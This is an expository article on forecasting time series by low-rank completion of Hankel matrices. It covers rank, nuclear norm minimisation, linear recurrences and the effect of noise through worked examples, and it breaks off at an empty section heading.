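# Forecasting a Time Series by Low-Rank Completion of a Hankel Matrix

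## What does it mean to forecast by filling in a matrix?

A time series is a list of measurements in order of time, such as monthly sales or daily temperatures, and forecasting means estimating the values that come next. One way to forecast is to write the series into a matrix, a rectangular table of numbers, so that each row repeats the row above it, shifted by one step. The future values are blanks in the lower right corner, and the forecaster fills them in so that the finished matrix has the lowest possible rank, a measure of how much independent information it holds. The method belongs to the field of matrix completion, which studies how to recover the missing entries of a matrix. It is closely related to singular spectrum analysis (SSA), an older forecasting method that smooths the same matrix and then continues the series by a fixed rule.

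Take the series 1, 2, 4, 8 and call the unknown next value $x$. In three rows of three, the series becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4 \\ 2 & 4 & 8 \\ 4 & 8 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The second row is twice the first. The third row starts with 4 and 8, which is four times the start of the first row, so it can only be a multiple of the first row if its last entry is 4 × 4 = 16. Most people would also guess 16 from the doubling, although we didn't explicitly use the doubling to calculate it.

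### The vocabulary, on the same example

A table like this is called a **Hankel matrix** because it is constant along each anti-diagonal, a line that runs from lower left to upper right. The 4 appears three times above and the 8 twice. The user chooses the number of rows, called the **window length**. Here it is 3, but 2 would also work, since the rows 1, 2, 4, 8 and 2, 4, 8, $x$ are proportional only when $x$ is 16.

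The **rank** of a matrix is the largest number of its rows that are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others. The rank here is 1 if $x = 16$, because every row is then a multiple of one row, and 2 for any other $x$.

The rank doesn't show how close a matrix is to having a lower rank. In the example, it is 2 at both $x = 15.999$ and $x = 1000$, though it drops to 1 at $x = 16$. **Singular values** do show this. Every matrix is a sum of rank-one matrices at right angles to one another, and the singular values are the sizes of those pieces. The number of nonzero singular values equals the rank. At $x = 16$ the example has one nonzero singular value, 21 (1² + 2² + 4²). At $x = 15$ it has two, about 20.25 and 0.25, and the second is small because the matrix is nearly of rank 1.

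The **nuclear norm** is the sum of the singular values. It is 21 at $x = 16$ and about 20.49 at $x = 15$. Unlike the rank, it changes smoothly enough to guide a search. It is also convex, so if the search finds no improvement nearby, it has found the best answer overall. Candès and Recht (2008) minimised it in place of the rank in *Exact Matrix Completion via Convex Optimization*, and most work on forecasting by completion does the same.

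The nuclear norm is only a substitute for rank, and here it gives the wrong forecast. It is lower at 15 than at the right answer, and it reaches its minimum, about 17.89, at $x = 5$. If the series is reversed to 8, 4, 2, 1, minimizing either rank or the nuclear norm gives one half. Whether a series grows or decays matters a great deal for the nuclear norm, and a later section shows when the two criteria agree.

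### The missing corner

In general there are $n$ observed values, which form the observed series $p_0$, and $m$ values to forecast. The completed series $p$ has $n + m$ values. Its Hankel matrix $S(p)$ has $L$ rows (the window length) and $K$ columns, with $L + K - 1 = n + m$, and the entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is $p_{i+j-1}$. The opening example has $n = 4$, $m = 1$ and $L = K = 3$. With six observed values, two to forecast and a window length of 4, the matrix looks like this, with boxes around the unknown entries:

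$$S(p) = \begin{pmatrix} p_1 & p_2 & p_3 & p_4 & p_5 \\ p_2 & p_3 & p_4 & p_5 & p_6 \\ p_3 & p_4 & p_5 & p_6 & \boxed{p_7} \\ p_4 & p_5 & p_6 & \boxed{p_7} & \boxed{p_8} \end{pmatrix}$$

An entry is missing exactly when $i + j - 1$ exceeds $n$. If $m$ is no larger than either $L$ or $K$, the missing entries form a triangle of $m(m+1)/2$ cells that contains only $m$ different unknowns.

The triangle of blank cells is usually small. In *Structured low-rank matrix completion for forecasting in time series analysis*, Gillard and Usevich (2018) forecast six months of accidental deaths in the United States from the previous 72 months. Their window length of 24 gives a 24 by 55 matrix with 21 of its 1,320 cells blank. But the triangle can also fill nearly half of a square matrix. If only 1, 2, 4 are known in the opening example, three of the nine cells are blank. Rank 1 still determines them, so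 the second row must be 2, 4, 8 and the third must be 4, 8, 16.

### Why low rank means a simple series

The rows of a Hankel matrix are stretches of the same series, each starting one step later than the row above. If a few rows generate all the others, a few stretches of the past account for everything that follows. For 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, each row is twice the row above, so the rank is 1. For the straight line 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, each row is twice the row above minus the row above that, so the rank is 2. A low rank nearly always means that the series follows a linear recurrence like these, a rule that gives each value as a fixed combination of the few before it. Random numbers follow no such rule, and their Hankel matrix has as high a rank as its shape allows.

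A general 100 by 100 matrix of rank 2 has 396 degrees of freedom, by Candès and Recht's formula, while a Hankel matrix of that size and rank has only four. The second count follows from a result in *Hankel low-rank approximation and completion in time series analysis and forecasting* (Gillard and Usevich, 2022) that series of rank $r$ form a family with $2r$ dimensions. Four numbers therefore fix all 199 values of the series. *Simple nuclear norm based algorithms for imputing missing data* (Butcher and Gillard, 2017) treats the rank in this sense, as the complexity of a model that would fit the data exactly.

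The forecast depends on the assumption that the series has low rank, and the simplest continuation may not be the true one. For example, the largest number of pieces into which 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 straight cuts can divide a cake is 1, 2, 4, 8 and 15. Given only the first four numbers, completion would wrongly forecast 16, because the series follows a cubic formula and has rank 4, which four observations are too few to reveal.

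### How this differs from guessing film ratings

Matrix completion is best known from recommender systems. In the Netflix problem, which Candès and Recht used as their leading example, each row is a user, each column is a film, and each user has rated only a few films. The company wants to estimate the missing ratings. It is plausible that the full matrix has low rank because a few factors may account for most of people's tastes.

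Candès and Recht proved that minimising the nuclear norm can solve this problem exactly. Suppose an $N$ by $N$ matrix has rank $r$, not too large, and the positions of the observed entries are chosen uniformly at random. If at least a constant times $N^{1.2} r \log N$ entries are observed, the method recovers most such matrices without error, with very high probability. Later work reduced the requirement to the order of $N r \log^2 N$ entries, and Panish and Villani (2025) restate it in this form in *Matrix Completion*.

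The theorem also requires incoherence, which means that the content of the matrix is spread over its rows and columns. Candès and Recht illustrated why with a rank-1 matrix that is zero everywhere except for a 1 in one corner. A random sample of 90% of its entries will contain only zeros one time in ten. The same problem can occur in forecasting. The series 0, 0, 0, 0, 1 has a Hankel matrix of rank 1 whose only nonzero entry is in the blank corner, and no method could forecast the 1 from the four zeros.

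The more serious obstacle for a forecaster is that the gaps are never placed at random. The triangle of gaps in the accidental-deaths matrix is only one of more than 10⁴⁵ ways to place 21 gaps among 1,320 cells, so a theorem that holds for nearly all placements can still fail for this one.

The entries of a Hankel matrix also cannot be chosen independently. A film rating fills one cell and doesn't directly constrain any other, whereas a forecast value fills every cell on an anti-diagonal. *Quasi-Hankel low-rank matrix completion* (Usevich and Comon, 2015) covers both cases with one formula, in which the completed matrix is a known part plus each unknown times a fixed pattern of cells. Each pattern is a single cell in the ratings problem and an anti-diagonal in the Hankel problem. Known values are repeated in the same way. The 1,299 filled cells of the accidental-deaths matrix contain only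 72 separate measurements, so the number of observed entries, which is the quantity used in the random-gap theorems, greatly overstates the evidence.

For these reasons, Gillard and Usevich (2018) set aside the standard recovery theorems, as Dai and Pelckmans had in *On the Nuclear Norm Heuristic for a Hankel Matrix Completion Problem* (2012). Theory for fixed patterns of gaps has developed more slowly. *Matrix Completion from General Deterministic Sampling Patterns* (2023) still described recovery from such patterns with the nuclear norm as relatively unclear. Shu, Li and colleagues, in *Exact Recovery of Non-Random Missing Multidimensional Time Series* (2025), used a modified Hankel construction to prove exact recovery for some non-random gaps, including those in forecasting.

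The repetition in a Hankel matrix prevents the usual theorems from applying, but it also makes forecasting possible. Suppose that a shop records sales of 50 products in an ordinary table, with one row per month. Next month's row is entirely blank. Candès and Recht pointed out that no method can recover a row with no observed entries, and Liu and Zhang (2019), in *Recovery of Future Data via Convolution Nuclear Norm Minimization*, identified this as the reason ordinary low-rank completion cannot forecast. Minimizing the nuclear norm fills the blank row with zeros, which are useless as a forecast, because a row of zeros adds nothing to any singular value. Shu and colleagues note that nuclear norm completion of multidimensional tables often returns exactly these zeros. In a Hankel matrix with $m$ smaller than both $L$ and $K$, every row and every column contains observed values, which can constrain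 the missing ones.

### Where the idea came from

Usevich and Comon trace matrix completion back to Prony's work in 1795. Dai and Pelckmans studied how to fill the same blank corner as a problem in system identification, the engineering field that infers how a system works from its recorded behaviour. They took the first $n$ values of a system's response to a brief impulse and asked whether minimizing the nuclear norm would recover the next $n - 1$. Standard techniques already solved that task easily, but Dai and Pelckmans wanted to understand the nuclear norm.

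Butcher and Gillard brought the idea to forecasting. They treated a forecast as a gap at the end of the series, so the same procedure could fill it and any gap in the middle. In a series of monthly wine sales, for example, they removed twelve months from the middle and the last twelve months, then filled both gaps. The procedure could either keep the observed values fixed or alter them slightly to reach a simpler series. In 2018, Gillard and Usevich treated these two cases as separate problems, one exact and one approximate, and studied what can be proved about each. Chakraborty, Dilip and Khare (2026), in *A Generalized Framework for Structured Low-Rank Approximation and Completion*, use a new algorithm but still forecast by masking the last values of a series and completing its Hankel matrix.

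The exact problem is to minimise the rank of $S(p)$ while keeping the first $n$ values of $p$ equal to $p_0$. Rank minimisation is intractable for matrices in general, but the Hankel case has a known solution. We still need to know which series this solution forecasts correctly and whether minimising the nuclear norm gives the same answer. Real data are also noisy. If the 8 in the opening example is changed to 8.1, the determinant of the matrix is −0.01 whatever $x$ is. Every forecast then gives rank 3, so minimising the rank gives no reason to choose 16 over a million. The approximate problem therefore lets the observed values move too, as long as their weighted distance from $p_0$ stays within a tolerance $\tau$. The forecaster then has to choose $\tau$ and decide which observations should count most.

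## What does exact completion forecast, and for which series?

Exact completion continues the shortest linear recurrence that the observed values follow. The forecaster doesn't need to know that recurrence, or even its length, beforehand. The forecast is correct if the series has low rank and the number of observed values is at least twice the rank. A small error in one measurement is enough to break the low-rank condition.

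### From low rank to a recurrence

Suppose that a Hankel matrix with $L$ rows has rank lower than $L$. Its rows are then linearly dependent, so there are multipliers $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_{L-1}$, not all zero, for which the multiplied rows add up to a row of zeros. Column $k$ contains the consecutive values $p_k, p_{k+1}, \dots, p_{k+L-1}$, so

$$\theta_0 p_k + \theta_1 p_{k+1} + \dots + \theta_{L-1} p_{k+L-1} = 0 .$$

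The same multipliers work in every column, so every run of $L$ consecutive values satisfies the same relation. If the last multiplier isn't zero, we can divide by it and solve for the newest value in the run, which gives a linear recurrence.

For the straight line 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 arranged in three rows, the multipliers are 1, −2 and 1, which gives $p_k = 2p_{k-1} - p_{k-2}$. Conversely, if a series follows a recurrence of order $r$, every row after the first $r$ is a combination of the $r$ rows above it, so the rank can't exceed $r$.

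A matrix with many rows may give a longer recurrence than necessary. But if the rank $r$ is smaller than both $L$ and $K$, a matrix of the same series with only $r + 1$ rows still has rank $r$, so the series satisfies a relation of order $r$. Gillard and Usevich add in their 2022 review that this shortest relation is unique up to a common factor.

### From a recurrence to a formula

To find out what such series look like, try $p_k = \lambda^k$ in a relation of order $r$. After division by $\lambda^k$, the relation becomes

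$$\theta_0 + \theta_1 \lambda + \dots + \theta_r \lambda^r = 0 ,$$

so $\lambda$ must be a root of the polynomial with coefficients $\theta_0, \dots, \theta_r$, called the **characteristic polynomial**. Sums and multiples of solutions are solutions too. If there are $r$ different nonzero roots, their $r$ exponentials can match any $r$ starting values, and the recurrence fixes everything after that. So every solution is a sum of these exponentials.

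A real root gives growth if its absolute value is above 1 and decay if it is below 1. Complex roots of a real polynomial come in conjugate pairs, and each pair produces a wave. For example, the series 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 follows $p_k = p_{k-1} - p_{k-2}$. Its characteristic polynomial is $z^2 - z + 1$, whose roots have absolute value 1 and lie at angles of 60 degrees above and below the real axis. Six steps of 60 degrees make a full turn, so the series repeats every six steps. If the roots had absolute value $\rho$ instead, the wave would be multiplied by $\rho^k$.

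If a root occurs more than once, there are too few different exponentials, and polynomials in $k$ make up the difference. A double root $\lambda$ contributes both $\lambda^k$ and $k\lambda^k$. The straight line is an example, because its polynomial $z^2 - 2z + 1$ has the double root 1. In general, a real series that follows a linear recurrence with nonzero first and last coefficients has the form

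$$p_k = \sum_j Q_j(k)\, \rho_j^k \cos(2\pi\omega_j k + \phi_j) ,$$

where each $Q_j$ is a polynomial, $\omega_j$ is a frequency and $\phi_j$ sets where the wave starts. A frequency of zero removes the wave and leaves a trend.

Every series of this kind also follows longer recurrences. The doubling series $p_k = 2p_{k-1}$ also satisfies $p_k = 4p_{k-2}$ and $p_k = -2p_{k-1} + 8p_{k-2}$. The last has the characteristic polynomial $(z - 2)(z + 4)$, whose root 2 comes from the doubling. The root −4 has nothing to do with the series and is harmless as long as the data are exact. *On signal and extraneous roots in Singular Spectrum Analysis* (2010) calls such roots extraneous and shows that they don't affect the form of the series.

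### Counting the rank

The rank is the number of roots of the shortest recurrence, counting a double root twice. Gillard and Usevich (2018) give the equivalent rule for the formula above, in which a term whose polynomial has degree $q$ adds $q + 1$ to the rank, or $2(q + 1)$ if it also contains a wave.

| Series | Shortest recurrence | Rank |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | $p_k = p_{k-1}$ | 1 |
| Exponential, $c\lambda^k$ | $p_k = \lambda p_{k-1}$ | 1 |
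| Straight line | $p_k = 2p_{k-1} - p_{k-2}$ | 2 |
| Wave, steady, growing or fading | $p_k = 2\rho\cos(2\pi\omega)\,p_{k-1} - \rho^2 p_{k-2}$ | 2 |
| Any pattern of period 12 | $p_k = p_{k-12}$ | at most 12 |
| Straight line plus a pattern of period 12 | $p_k = p_{k-1} + p_{k-12} - p_{k-13}$ | at most 13 |

The table gives only an upper limit in the last two rows because a particular series may need a shorter recurrence. *Semi-nonparametric singular spectrum analysis with projection* (2015) gives a more visual reason for the straight line's rank of 2. Each stretch of a line is a combination of a constant stretch and the ramp 0, 1, 2, 3 and so on.

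A monthly pattern that repeats every year has rank at most 12 because $z^{12} - 1$ has twelve roots. The root 1 gives the average level. Ten others form five pairs, which give waves with periods of 12, 6, 4, 3 and 2.4 months. The last root, −1, gives a component that changes sign every month. A smooth seasonal pattern needs only some of these roots, and a single annual wave around a fixed level has rank 3.

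The rank also depends on how the seasonal pattern changes over time. If the swings grow by a fixed percentage each month, the whole pattern is multiplied by an exponential and the rank is still at most 12. If they grow by a fixed amount each month, every root becomes double and the rank can reach 24.

*Particularities and commonalities of singular spectrum analysis* (Golyandina, 2019) describes a model fitted to real monthly sales of fortified wine. The model consists of a slowly falling exponential and five waves with periods of 12, 5.97, 4, 3.02 and 2.39 months, so its rank is 11. The periods are almost exactly those of an annual pattern, although the method received no information about the calendar.

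### How the rank depends on the window length

Each series of fixed length has a number $d$ such that its Hankel matrix has rank

$$\operatorname{rank} S(p) = \min(L, K, d)$$

for every window length. Gillard and Usevich take this result from a book by Heinig and Rost, which they call the most complete reference on the algebra of Hankel matrices. If a series of ten values has $d = 3$, for example, the rank for $L = 1, 2, \dots, 10$ is 1, 2, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 2, 1. The rank is as high as the shape of the matrix allows until it reaches $d$. It then stays level until the matrix has too few columns.

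The window length therefore makes no difference to an exact completion once both dimensions of the matrix exceed the rank. With a shorter window, the rank of the series can't be determined, because a matrix with only two rows has rank at most 2 even if the series has rank 20. This independence from window length is specific to the exact rank problem and doesn't carry over to the nuclear norm, which depends on the shape of the matrix.

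### The completion theorem

Suppose that the $n$ observed values come from a series of finite rank $r$ with nonzero roots, and that

$$r \le \frac{n}{2}, \qquad r < L, \qquad r < K .$$

Then exactly one choice of the $m$ missing values minimises the rank of $S(p)$, and that choice continues the recurrence of the series.

Gillard and Usevich credit the solution to Iohvidov for square matrices and to Heinig and Rost for rectangular ones. *Solvability of the Hankel determinant problem for real sequences* (2016) describes Iohvidov's 1969 approach, which keeps the opening terms of a sequence and replaces the rest with terms generated by a linear recurrence, so that even the infinite Hankel matrix has rank $r$.

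A small case shows why the theorem holds. Suppose that we have observed the first four values of the wave above, 1, 1, 0, −1, and want the fifth:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 0 \\ 1 & 0 & -1 \\ 0 & -1 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The two-by-two block in the upper left corner has determinant −1, so the rank is at least 2 for every $x$. The determinant of the whole matrix is $-1 - x$, which is zero only at $x = -1$, the true next value. Any other $x$ gives rank 3.

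The general proof repeats this step. Take a square block with $r + 1$ rows that has the first unknown, $p_{n+1}$, in its lower right corner. Such a block fits in the matrix because $L$ and $K$ are both larger than $r$. Its other entries are the last $2r$ observed values, which exist because $n \ge 2r$. The determinant of the block is

$$D\, p_{n+1} + \text{terms without } p_{n+1} ,$$

where $D$ is the determinant of the $r$ by $r$ block above and to the left of the unknown. In a series of rank $r$ with nonzero roots, $D$ is never zero. The rank therefore can't fall below $r$, and only one value of $p_{n+1}$ keeps it from rising to $r + 1$. The recurrence keeps the rank at $r$, so it must produce that value. With $p_{n+1}$ settled, the same argument fixes $p_{n+2}$, and so on to the end of the forecast.

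The 2018 version of the theorem allowed $r$ to equal $L$ or $K$, but the 2022 review requires it to be smaller. The stricter condition is necessary. Write the straight line 1, 2, 3, 4 in two rows, with $x$ as the missing fifth value:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 3 & 4 \\ 2 & 3 & 4 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

The line has rank 2 and the matrix has only two rows, so the matrix has rank 2 for every $x$ and the completion is not unique. With a third row, only $x = 5$ would give rank 2. For the accidental-deaths data, with 72 observed months and a window length of 24, the theorem covers ranks up to 23. That would be enough for a straight line plus any annual pattern, if the data followed such a model exactly.

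### How many observations are enough?

A recurrence of order $r$ has $r$ unknown coefficients. Each observation after the first $r$ gives one equation for them, so $2r$ observations give the $r$ equations needed. The Berlekamp–Massey algorithm, a method from coding theory and cryptography, finds the shortest recurrence that a finite sequence satisfies. *The Berlekamp-Massey Algorithm revisited* (2022) also takes the first $2r$ terms as input for a recurrence of order at most $r$. *The Berlekamp-Massey Algorithm via Minimal Polynomials* (2010) notes that some derivations of the algorithm use Hankel matrices, including one that draws on Iohvidov's work.

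The cake-cutting numbers 1, 2, 4, 8, 15, 26, 42, 64, 93 have rank 4, so the theorem requires eight observations. The first four gave a forecast of 16 instead of 15. With five, six or seven, exact completion gives no forecast, because every possible next value produces the same rank. With eight observations and a five-by-five matrix, it gives a unique forecast of 93, which is correct.

The first four numbers fit the doubling perfectly, so the forecaster can't tell from them that 16 is wrong. *Mathematics and Efficiency of Song's CVP Hardness Reduction* (2026) states more generally that a recurrence obtained from a finite Hankel matrix need not hold beyond the values in that matrix. The condition $r \le n/2$ is therefore an assumption about the process that generated the data. The forecaster can't verify it from the data alone, although a recurrence of order 2 that has held for 70 observations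 is much more convincing than one that has held for four.

### What a small error does

The theorem also assumes that the observations are exact. Suppose that the doubling series 1, 2, 4, 8 contains one measurement error and reads 1, 2, 4.1, 8. The matrix is now

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 & 4.1 \\ 2 & 4.1 & 8 \\ 4.1 & 8 & x \end{pmatrix}$$

and its determinant is $0.1x - 1.721$. Rank 1 is no longer possible, since the second row isn't twice the first. The lowest possible rank is 2, at $x = 17.21$. An error of 0.1 in the data has become an error of 1.21 in the forecast.

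Later forecasts are much worse. The four values determine the recurrence $p_k = -2p_{k-1} + 8.1p_{k-2}$, which is almost the same as one of the longer recurrences for doubling given above. Its roots are about 2.02 and −4.02. With exact data, the root near −4 would have no effect, but the error introduces a small component from that root, which roughly quadruples in size at every step. The next six forecasts are 17.21, 30.38, 78.64, 88.80, 459.40 and −199.55, while the true values are 16, 32, 64, 128, 256 and 512. A smaller error would delay this divergence but not prevent it. Golyandina and Korobeynikov (2012), in *Basic Singular Spectrum Analysis and Forecasting with R*, warn of this instability when extraneous roots have absolute values above 1.

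An error in the last observation can instead leave the series with no forecast. For the series 1, 2, 4, 8.1, every $x$ gives rank 3. The determinant doesn't depend on $x$ because the coefficient of $x$ is $1 \times 4 - 2 \times 2 = 0$.

The four values do follow a relation of order 2, but it is

$$2p_k - p_{k+1} + 0 \cdot p_{k+2} = 0 .$$

The relation holds for $k = 1$ and $k = 2$, where it reduces to $2 = 2 \cdot 1$ and $4 = 2 \cdot 2$. The coefficient of the newest value is zero, so the relation doesn't constrain 8.1 and can't produce the value after it. In the SSA literature, a series is *continuable* if this leading coefficient is nonzero. The theorem assumes that the observations are the start of an infinite series with a proper recurrence of order $r$, which excludes series that aren't continuable.

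Heinig and Rost's complete description of finite series includes this case. Besides the usual exponentials, waves and polynomials, it includes separate corrections to a few values at the beginning or the end. Here the series is 1, 2, 4, 8 with a correction of 0.1 to the last value. The doubling contributes one unit of rank and the correction another. Adding any further value leaves the correction one place from the end, which raises the rank to three.

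A longer record doesn't help if the error is in the last observed value. For the series 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32.1 and a four-by-four matrix, the rank is 3 whatever the seventh value is. Rank therefore gives no reason to prefer one forecast to another, even though the matrix is never of full rank.

Usevich and Comon describe a nonzero leading coefficient as the generic case, meaning that randomly chosen data will almost never make it exactly zero. Unfortunately, a coefficient close to zero is nearly as bad. If the third observation is $4 + \varepsilon$ and the fourth is $8 + \delta$, the forecast is

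$$x = 16 + 12\varepsilon + \varepsilon^2 - 4\delta + \frac{\delta^2}{\varepsilon} .$$

The last term has a small denominator. With $\delta = 0.1$, the forecast is 25.61 if the third observation is 4.001 and 5.59 if it is 3.999. Real measurements of sales or temperature are not accurate enough for a method whose forecast changes by about 20 when one observation changes by 0.002.

### Series with no short recurrence

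Adding random noise to a low-rank series almost always gives its Hankel matrix full rank, which is also the rank of noise alone. *SSA and linear recurrent formulae*, a page on a Cardiff University website, says that the matrix of a real-life series usually has full rank. If the 72 months of accidental deaths were arranged in 24 rows, the known entries would then already give the matrix rank 24, and every forecast would leave the rank the same. Completing a 37 by 37 matrix would normally give a single value for month 73, but that value would come from a recurrence with 36 coefficients that reproduces every irregularity in the record.

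Even a smooth series without noise can lack a finite recurrence. The numbers 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on form a Hankel matrix called the Hilbert matrix, which has full rank at every size. But its singular values fall quickly, from about 1.57 to 0.000003 in the five-by-five case, so a matrix of much lower rank is very close to it. Given the first four numbers, exact completion forecasts 7/36, or about 0.194, for the next, and the true value is 0.2.

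Golyandina writes that real-world series rarely have components of exactly finite rank, but that finite-rank series can approximate slowly varying trends. Short recurrences can likewise approximate a very broad class of series, according to the Cardiff page. Golyandina writes that a wave whose frequency keeps changing is harder to treat as one series, because no single recurrence suits all of it.

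Abrupt changes cause more trouble. *Heterogeneities in time series and SSA*, another page on the Cardiff website, explains that after a change in the mechanism behind a series, new stretches of it are no longer close to combinations of the old ones. Consider a series that jumps from a level of 1 to a level of 3, with four observations in all:

| Observed values | Forecast by exact completion |
|---|---|
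| 1, 1, 1, 3 | none, every value gives rank 3 |
| 1, 1, 3, 3 | 9 |
| 1, 3, 3, 3 | 3 |

Immediately after the jump, the series isn't continuable. One step later, the lowest-rank completion continues the jump as growth, with each value three times the value two steps before. The forecast is sensible only in the last case.

The final row works because the early value acts as a correction at the beginning of the series, which adds one to the rank. In general, a jump after $b$ observations adds $b$ to the rank of the new pattern. If the new pattern has rank $r$, the theorem then requires $2(b + r)$ observations, of which $b + 2r$ must come after the jump. If a level changed after three years of monthly data, exact completion would need another 38 months of data to forecast the new level reliably. A forecaster who knew about the change could discard the old data and start again with two observations.

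Autoregressive series are the most instructive exception, because they come with a recurrence of their own. In an autoregressive model, each value is a fixed combination of earlier values plus a new random shock:

$$p_k = a_1 p_{k-1} + \dots + a_r p_{k-r} + \varepsilon_k .$$

Golyandina stresses that the model for an autoregressive series is totally different from that for a low-rank series with noise, though the two series look alike. Noise added to a low-rank series affects only the measurements, whereas an autoregressive shock enters the series itself and influences every later value. With such shocks, the series satisfies no exact recurrence, and its Hankel matrix has full rank.

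The best forecasts of an autoregressive series follow a recurrence. Future shocks average zero, so the forecast leaves them out and applies the coefficients to the latest values. If each value is half the previous one plus a shock, and the latest value is 8, the best forecasts of the next three values are 4, 2 and 1. The Hankel matrix of these forecasts has rank 1, although the Hankel matrix of the past observations has full rank. Exact completion looks for one recurrence that fits both the past and the future, but the past values of an autoregressive series don't follow any short recurrence.

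The distinction affects the forecast even if the recurrence is the same. Suppose the observations are 10, 12, 11, 13. If they are a constant level plus independent measurement errors of equal variance, the best estimate of the next value is their average, 11.5. If they are a random walk, in which every value is the previous one plus a shock, the best forecast is the latest value, 13. Both models continue with $p_k = p_{k-1}$, but from different starting values. Exact completion instead fits a recurrence of order 2 to all four numbers and forecasts about 12.09.

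## When does the nuclear norm give the same forecast as the rank?

Minimising the nuclear norm gives the lowest-rank forecast for a decaying exponential, and also for one that stays level or grows slowly if the horizon is short enough. When growth is fast, the forecast is too low, and when half the matrix is blank, it can retrace the past in reverse. Series with several components need faster decay or more past data for the two forecasts to agree.

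### Why the nuclear norm replaces the rank

The nuclear norm is needed only when the data are noisy, a case in which Gillard and Usevich note that minimising the rank has no known solution. When the data are exact, the recurrence already gives the forecast.

The nuclear norm is usually justified as the **convex envelope** of the rank on a bounded set, meaning the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank there. For example, a number between −1 and 1 is a one-by-one matrix whose rank is 0 if the number is zero and 1 otherwise. On this interval, the largest convex function that never exceeds the rank is the absolute value.

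The same holds for larger matrices whose singular values are all at most 1. The rank counts the nonzero singular values and the nuclear norm adds them up, so the nuclear norm can't exceed the rank. No other convex function that never exceeds the rank can exceed the nuclear norm. For example, a matrix with singular values 0.7 and 0.2 is a weighted average of matrices with the same singular vectors and singular values of 0 or 1. With the same weights, the average rank of those matrices is 0.9, so a convex function that never exceeds the rank can be at most 0.9 here, which is the nuclear norm. If the singular values are bounded by some other number, the envelope is the nuclear norm divided by that number, which has the same minimiser.

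This argument doesn't guarantee a correct forecast. The nuclear norm is the envelope over all matrices of bounded size, but the forecaster only considers matrices that contain the observed data. If the observations are 2 and 4, the two-by-two matrix has rank 1 when the next value is 8 and rank 2 otherwise. On an interval around 8, the envelope of the rank as a function of the next value alone would be V-shaped with its minimum at 8, but constructing it requires already knowing that the answer is 8.

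Usevich and Comon (2016), in *Hankel low-rank matrix completion*, studied when the nuclear norm and the rank give the same forecast on exact data. They chose exact data because one must understand the exact case before the approximate one, and because Candès and Plan had shown that a result on exact completion lets one use the nuclear norm on noisy data too, if the noise is small enough.

Suppose an error changes the halving series 8, 4, 2, 1 to 8, 4, 2, 1.1. In a 3 × 3 Hankel matrix, every next value now gives rank 3, so exact completion gives no forecast. Minimising the nuclear norm gives about 0.51, close to the true value of 0.5. For the doubling series with a similar error, 1, 2, 4, 8.1, it gives about 5, which is almost the same as its forecast without the error but far from the true value of 16. The nuclear norm forecast is stable in both cases, but it is useful only for the halving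 series, where it would also be right on exact data.

### Two observations and one forecast

The smallest case can be solved by hand. Let the observations be $a$ and $b$, with $a$ positive, and let $x$ be the next value:

$$\begin{pmatrix} a & b \\ b & x \end{pmatrix}$$

A two-by-two matrix has two singular values. Their squares add up to the sum of the squared entries (the squared Frobenius norm), and their product is the absolute value of the determinant. The nuclear norm is therefore

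$$\sqrt{a^2 + 2b^2 + x^2 + 2\,|ax - b^2|} .$$

The matrix has rank 1 when $x = b^2/a$. Above that point, the expression simplifies to $a + x$, which rises with $x$. Below it, the expression becomes

$$\sqrt{(x - a)^2 + 4b^2} ,$$

which would be lowest at $x = a$.

The forecast depends on which of these two points comes first. For the observations 4, 2, the rank-1 value is 1. The nuclear norm falls as $x$ increases towards 1 and would keep falling until 4, but at 1 it starts to rise. The forecast is therefore 1, which matches the rank-1 value. For the observations 2, 4, the rank-1 value is 8, but the nuclear norm stops falling at 2, so the forecast is 2. The norm is 8 at $x = 2$ and 10 at $x = 8$.

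Minimising the nuclear norm gives the rank-1 forecast if $|b| \le a$. If the series grows, the forecast is instead $a$, the second-to-last value.

### When half the matrix is missing

The two-by-two case belongs to a family in which the matrix is square, the observations fill it down to the main anti-diagonal, and the entries below it are missing ($L = K = n = m + 1$). Dai and Pelckmans proved that the nuclear norm recovers $1, \lambda, \lambda^2, \dots$ from this pattern if $\lambda$ is real and strictly between −1 and 1. Usevich and Comon extended the result to complex $\lambda$ and also analyzed values outside that range.

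If $|\lambda| < 1$, the correct continuation is the only minimiser. If $|\lambda| = 1$, the correct continuation is still a minimiser. If $|\lambda| > 1$, the nuclear norm gives

$$p_{n+k} = \frac{p_n}{\bar\lambda^{\,k}}, \qquad k = 1, \dots, m,$$

where the bar denotes the complex conjugate. The forecast then decays at the rate at which the past grew. For the observations 1, 2, 4, 8 in a four-by-four matrix, the next three values should be 16, 32 and 64, and the nuclear norm gives 4, 2 and 1.

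The proof for growing series explains the reflection. Reversing the order of the rows doesn't change the singular values, and it turns the main anti-diagonal into the main diagonal:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 8 & p_5 & p_6 & p_7 \\ 4 & 8 & p_5 & p_6 \\ 2 & 4 & 8 & p_5 \\ 1 & 2 & 4 & 8 \end{pmatrix}$$

The nuclear norm of a matrix is never less than the sum of its diagonal entries. Here that sum is 32 whatever the forecast is, because the last observation fills the diagonal. The nuclear norm equals 32 only if the matrix is symmetric and has no negative eigenvalues. The matrix is symmetric only if the missing values mirror the known ones, so that $p_5 = 4$, $p_6 = 2$ and $p_7 = 1$. With these values it also has no negative eigenvalues, so they give the minimum nuclear norm of 32. The correct continuation has a nuclear norm of 85.

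The same argument applies to some series that aren't exponential. For the straight line 1, 2, 3, 4, the mirrored matrix also has no negative eigenvalues, so minimizing the nuclear norm gives the forecast 3, 2, 1. The trend reverses immediately after the last observation. The completed matrix has a nuclear norm of 16 with this forecast and about 18.33 with the correct one, 5, 6, 7.

The nuclear norm and the rank can give different forecasts largely because of where the missing values are. *Spectral Compressed Sensing via Structured Matrix Completion* (2013) also minimises the nuclear norm of Hankel-type matrices, but it observes the series at a small sample of scattered times. Under mild incoherence conditions, the method exactly recovers all $n$ values of a mixture of $r$ sinusoids once the number of samples exceeds the order of $r \log^2 n$. Most gaps in such a sample have observations on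 both sides to constrain the missing values, whereas a forecaster has only the observations before the gap.

### How to prove that a forecast is optimal

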